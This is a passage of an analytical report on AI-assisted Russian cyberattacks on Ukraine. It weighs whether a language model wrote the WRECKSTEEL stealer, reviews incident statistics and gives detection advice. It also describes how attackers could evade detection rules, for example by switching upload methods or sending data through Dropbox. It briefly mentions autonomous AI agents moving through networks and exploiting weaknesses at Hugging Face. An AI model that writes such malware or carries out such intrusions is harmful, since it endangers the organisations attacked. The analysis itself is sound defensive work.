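The analysts may have found a chatbot's remark left in the code, but that would have justified a firmer claim than "reason to believe", so they more likely relied on style. Comparing the scripts with the group's older stealer would have helped only somewhat, because a new programmer or code copied from a public repository would change the style just as abruptly as AI.

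SSSCIP would have needed another source for prompts, accounts or provider logs, such as the server that received the stolen files or a foreign partner. Nothing it has published suggests that it had them, and if it had, it would probably have worded its judgement less cautiously. If the judgement rests on style, its value depends mostly on how well CERT-UA's analysts know how often the same features appear in attackers' scripts written by people.

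## What AI-written scripts changed in this campaign and after it

If SSSCIP is right that a language model wrote the PowerShell scripts, victims would have noticed no difference. The 2025 scripts did the same job as the 2024 stealer, which nobody has linked to AI. AI may have saved the attackers time or let them manage with less skill, but nobody has described any new ability it gave them. Even these gains are inferences, because neither CERT-UA nor SSSCIP has said how UAC-0219 benefited from using AI.

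### Time and skill

AI probably saved the attackers little time. The script lists files by extension, captures the screen and runs curl.exe, and a competent PowerShell programmer could write it in a day or less. UAC-0218 made much the same conversion with HOMESTEEL, keeping the logic but using a shorter list of file types and a slightly different upload method. SSSCIP did not suggest that AI wrote that version.

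AI may have mattered more by making up for a lack of skill. *Огляд національної системи кібербезпеки України 2025*, a review of the country's cybersecurity by the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, names UAC-0219 among six clusters that Russia formed to expand its operations. This ties the cluster to Russia more plainly than SSSCIP has, though the Council gives no evidence for it. The review also reports that Russia brought "fresh blood" into its attacks, including people with basic skills, fraudsters and graduates of military colleges. It does not say who joined which cluster. If UAC-0219 got the beginners, a model could have written code that they lacked the skill to write themselves.

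Without AI, beginners could still have rented a commercial stealer such as Lumma, which the Council says attackers also used against Ukraine, or copied public code, as UAC-0226 did. A model's advantage over both is that it produces code antivirus companies have not seen before.

The Defense Council does not connect WRECKSTEEL with AI. It lists the malware next to HOMESTEEL as a purpose-built stealer and leaves it out of the passage on AI. This omission suggests that the Ukrainian government does not regard WRECKSTEEL as a leading case of AI use, and it is better evidence of that than the malware's absence from a news story, but it falls well short of a denial.

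### The rise and decline of "Steal & Go"

SSSCIP explains "Steal & Go" as a reaction to how quickly its defenders find and block the attackers' command servers, which it says takes only a few hours. Spying malware that stays on a computer must keep contacting such a server to receive orders and send back what it finds. Once defenders block the server, the attackers lose access to every infected computer that depends on it. A script that finishes quickly needs its server only briefly. SSSCIP added in its next overview that a short stay also lowers the risk of detection.

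This explanation makes the agency look good, but it is plausible. Setting up a scheduled task takes only a line or two of PowerShell, so the attackers probably left persistence out on purpose.

Code that is quick to write would suit the tactic. If defenders learn to recognise a script within a day, the attacker loses far less work when it took ten minutes with a chatbot than when it took a month. The attacker could even give each victim a different version, which UAC-0219's separate loader made easy.

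Nobody has shown that AI-written scripts changed anything. CERT-UA has not said how many versions of the PowerShell script it found. Dozens of versions within a few weeks would suggest that the attackers were generating code with little effort, whereas a single script used in every attack would mean that AI had saved them a day's work once. The attackers also needed hijacked email accounts and a new server whenever defenders blocked the old one, and a model that writes scripts doesn't provide these.

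In the second half of 2025, SSSCIP saw attackers gradually shift from one-time theft to keeping access, often through legitimate remote-access services. Some returned to systems they had already broken into, perhaps to test whether old passwords still worked. The Defense Council reports the same shift but cites SSSCIP's overview, so both reports rest on a single observation. Using legitimate services would help attackers get around fast blocking, since an agency can't simply cut off a service that offices use for real work.

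It is unknown whether UAC-0219 also changed its methods. The decline of "Steal & Go" did not necessarily make AI less useful to attackers in general. In the GREYVIBE case, much of the code that looked AI-written was for controlling computers over a longer period.

### More attackers, or more labels

SSSCIP's head, Brigadier General Oleksandr Potii, thinks that AI made a difference. In RIA's *Head of SSSCIP*, an interview on a page last updated in February 2026, he said that attackers used AI mainly to write phishing messages in 2024, and that in 2025 the agency saw malware created with AI and malware that used AI while running. He also said that Russia was recruiting more people for its attacks, "often compensating for a lack of quality with quantity", and that SSSCIP had begun tracking about 20 new clusters in a year.

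These remarks fit WRECKSTEEL well, since inexperienced recruits with a chatbot could have produced such a simple stealer. But Potii called AI "an additional factor" and did not say that it had produced the new clusters. The interview's only example of advanced malware is LAMEHUG, which CERT-UA attributes to APT28, a group with long experience.

Clusters also don't necessarily correspond to separate teams. SSSCIP treated the activity it now calls UAC-0233 as a single incident in the first half of 2025, and gave it a number only when the attacks increased. Twenty new clusters could therefore be twenty new teams, or a few busy ones that, like Sandworm, each have several numbers.

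### What the incident figures can show

If AI had let Russia launch far more attacks, one would expect the number of incidents to climb.

| Half-year | All incidents | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2024 | 2,575 | 1 | 10 | 2,454 | 110 |
| First half of 2025 | 3,018 | 1 | 6 | 2,944 | 67 |
| Second half of 2025 | 2,909 | 0 | 5 | 2,895 | 9 |
| First half of 2026 | 3,309 | – | – | – | – |

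The first three rows come from SSSCIP's overviews. The last total comes from *На 10% зросла кількість опрацьованих CERT-UA кіберінцидентів в першому півріччі* (2026), a report in the Ukrainian computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение. The report gives no breakdown by severity.

The total rose by 17%, fell by 4% and then rose by 14%. The 4% fall came in a year when, according to the Defense Council, attackers' use of AI became widespread. By the Council's count, critical and high-severity incidents fell from 59 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Of the 59, 48 came in the first half of 2024 and 11 in the second, so most of the decline came before the earliest signs of UAC-0219, which date from autumn 2024.

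AI may still have made a difference. There might have been even fewer attacks without it, and there is no comparable country attacked without AI to check against. SSSCIP's categories also don't separate out AI-assisted incidents.

Better detection raises the total too, as SSSCIP acknowledges. According to the Defense Council, SSSCIP's State Cyber Protection Centre connected 24 more organisations to its network monitoring during 2025, which can add incidents that would have gone unseen before. The total also leaves out some attacks. SSSCIP warns that the apparent fall in attacks on the military in late 2025 is misleading, because military cyber units handle many of those incidents themselves. If UAC-0219 was spying on the Defense Forces, as SSSCIP wrote, some of its attacks may be missing from the total.

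The numbers also depend heavily on which agency is counting. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped 3,010 "critical" incidents and attacks in 2025, according to the Defense Council, while SSSCIP recorded one critical incident that year. UNN's *Over 500 cyber incidents targeting government and defense structures detected in Ukraine* gives 535 incidents for the first half of 2025, apparently from SSSCIP's State Cyber Protection Centre. The centre handled 248 in the first half of 2026, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Державний центр кіберзахисту в першому півріччі опрацював 248 кіберінцидентів* (2026). If the two figures are comparable, trends differ even within SSSCIP, since the centre's count fell by more than half while CERT-UA's rose by about 10%.

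### The 2,500% increase

*Ukraine Combats AI Cyberattacks* (Ilves and Rogers, 2026), an October 2026 article for the think tank CEPA, gives a much more dramatic figure. It attributes to AI a 2,500% increase in low-severity attacks in the first half of 2026, compared with the previous year. The article links to an SSSCIP document for the figure but does not give the number of attacks in either period.

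An increase of 2,500% means 26 times as many incidents, so the result depends heavily on which period is the baseline. SSSCIP recorded 67 low-severity incidents in the first half of 2025. Twenty-six times that is 1,742, which would be more than half of all incidents in the first half of 2026, and medium-severity incidents would have had to fall by almost half. The second half of 2025 had only 9 low-severity incidents, which would give 234, about 7% of the total.

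The smaller baseline is much more likely, because SSSCIP's severity tables compare each half-year with the one immediately before it, and the second half of 2025 also belongs to "the previous year". If so, the percentage is huge mainly because the count started at only 9. The new count would be about 234 low-severity incidents, roughly double the 110 that SSSCIP recorded in the second half of 2024. Nobody took the fall from 110 to 9 within a year as a sign that attackers had stopped using AI. A change in how analysts grade minor incidents could explain much of both the fall and the rise.

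Ilves and Rogers offer no evidence that AI caused the increase. In a passage quoted from its overview of the same half-year, CERT-UA said attackers were relying less on technical complexity than on deception and users' trust. AI can help with deception, and Компьютерное Обозрение reported in July that AI was making phishing and malware campaigns larger and more convincing. Some of the additional attacks may well have involved AI, but neither statement is evidence that it caused the whole increase.

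### How far AI use spread

The Defense Council describes much wider Russian use of AI than scripts like WRECKSTEEL. Attackers sent soldiers faked voice messages in Ukrainian and used chatbots to recruit civilians for sabotage and arson. Russian and other state-linked groups used ChatGPT and Gemini to study targets and write malicious code, and some ran open models such as Llama 3 on their own servers, where no AI company could block them. The Council cites Microsoft, Google and OpenAI for much of this, so its account is only partly based on what Ukrainian investigators found themselves.

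The Council concludes that AI gives attackers a strategic advantage because they use it to automate and adapt whole operations, while defenders use it mostly for analysts' routine tasks. That may be right about the tools, but the advantage isn't yet evident in the most damaging attacks. RIA considers 2025 the first year of the full-scale war without a cyberattack that had a major effect on Ukrainian society. However, successful spying is less visible than an attack that stops a railway from selling tickets online, so an advantage in stealing documents could go unnoticed for years.

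*H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026), by the threat intelligence vendor Recorded Future, found that most attackers in the first half of 2026 used AI to improve methods they already had, and seldom to run attacks autonomously. This is probably closer to what happened with WRECKSTEEL. One of the report's examples is CANFAIL, malware used against Ukrainian organisations. Reporting on CANFAIL described decoy code written by a language model, which can waste an analyst's time. The accounts of WRECKSTEEL do not mention this use of AI-written code.

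Ilves and Rogers write that Russian AI agents already move from machine to machine inside Ukrainian networks and report back to human operators, but they cite no case. This kind of attack is certainly possible by now. Recorded Future points to a July 2026 incident at Hugging Face in which autonomous agents found and exploited weaknesses with little human help. Such an attack would be a much bigger change than the use of a stealer that AI wrote in advance.

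### What defenders can still detect

Scripts that are easy to produce and discard do the most harm to signature detection, which looks for recorded features of known malware, such as a file's hash or a distinctive line of code. Changing one character gives a file a new hash, and a model can rewrite the whole script to remove the distinctive lines. Attackers were already doing this with tools that scramble code, so AI has weakened a defence that had never been very strong against scripts.

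What a stealer has to do is much harder to change. Every version of WRECKSTEEL must open many documents and send them somewhere. Recorded Future advises defenders to look for suspicious sequences of behaviour instead of isolated events, which is good advice here because each step can be legitimate on its own. Backup programs read thousands of documents, and administrators routinely use PowerShell and curl.exe. But very few office programs arrive from a file-sharing site, start PowerShell, read hundreds of documents and upload them to an unfamiliar server.

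Rules based on a particular tool or destination are easier to evade than rules based on how much data leaves the computer. If defenders watch for curl.exe, the attackers can ask a model for a version that uploads with PowerShell itself. If defenders watch for unfamiliar servers, the attackers can use Dropbox, as UAC-0010 already does. Large uploads to Dropbox raise far less suspicion, according to SSSCIP. Attackers can make the amount of data less obvious by sending it slowly, but then the script has to stay on the computer longer and "Steal & Go" loses its main advantage.

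Stopping the loader before anything is uploaded is better still. Administrators can set Windows to open .js and .vbs files in a text editor instead of running them, which would probably have stopped many of these attacks before the PowerShell script arrived. Removing users' administrator rights would help less, because the stealer can copy any document the victim can open.

Watching behaviour also requires monitoring software on the victim's computer. According to the Defense Council, SSSCIP's centre provides such protection to 97 organisations, with more than 46,500 workstations and servers. The council calls the gap in equipment between the centre and the regions critical. Local authorities accounted for 2,115 of the incidents CERT-UA handled in 2025, more than any other sector. Many local authorities may have little more than ordinary antivirus software, the defence a newly written script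 is most likely to get past.
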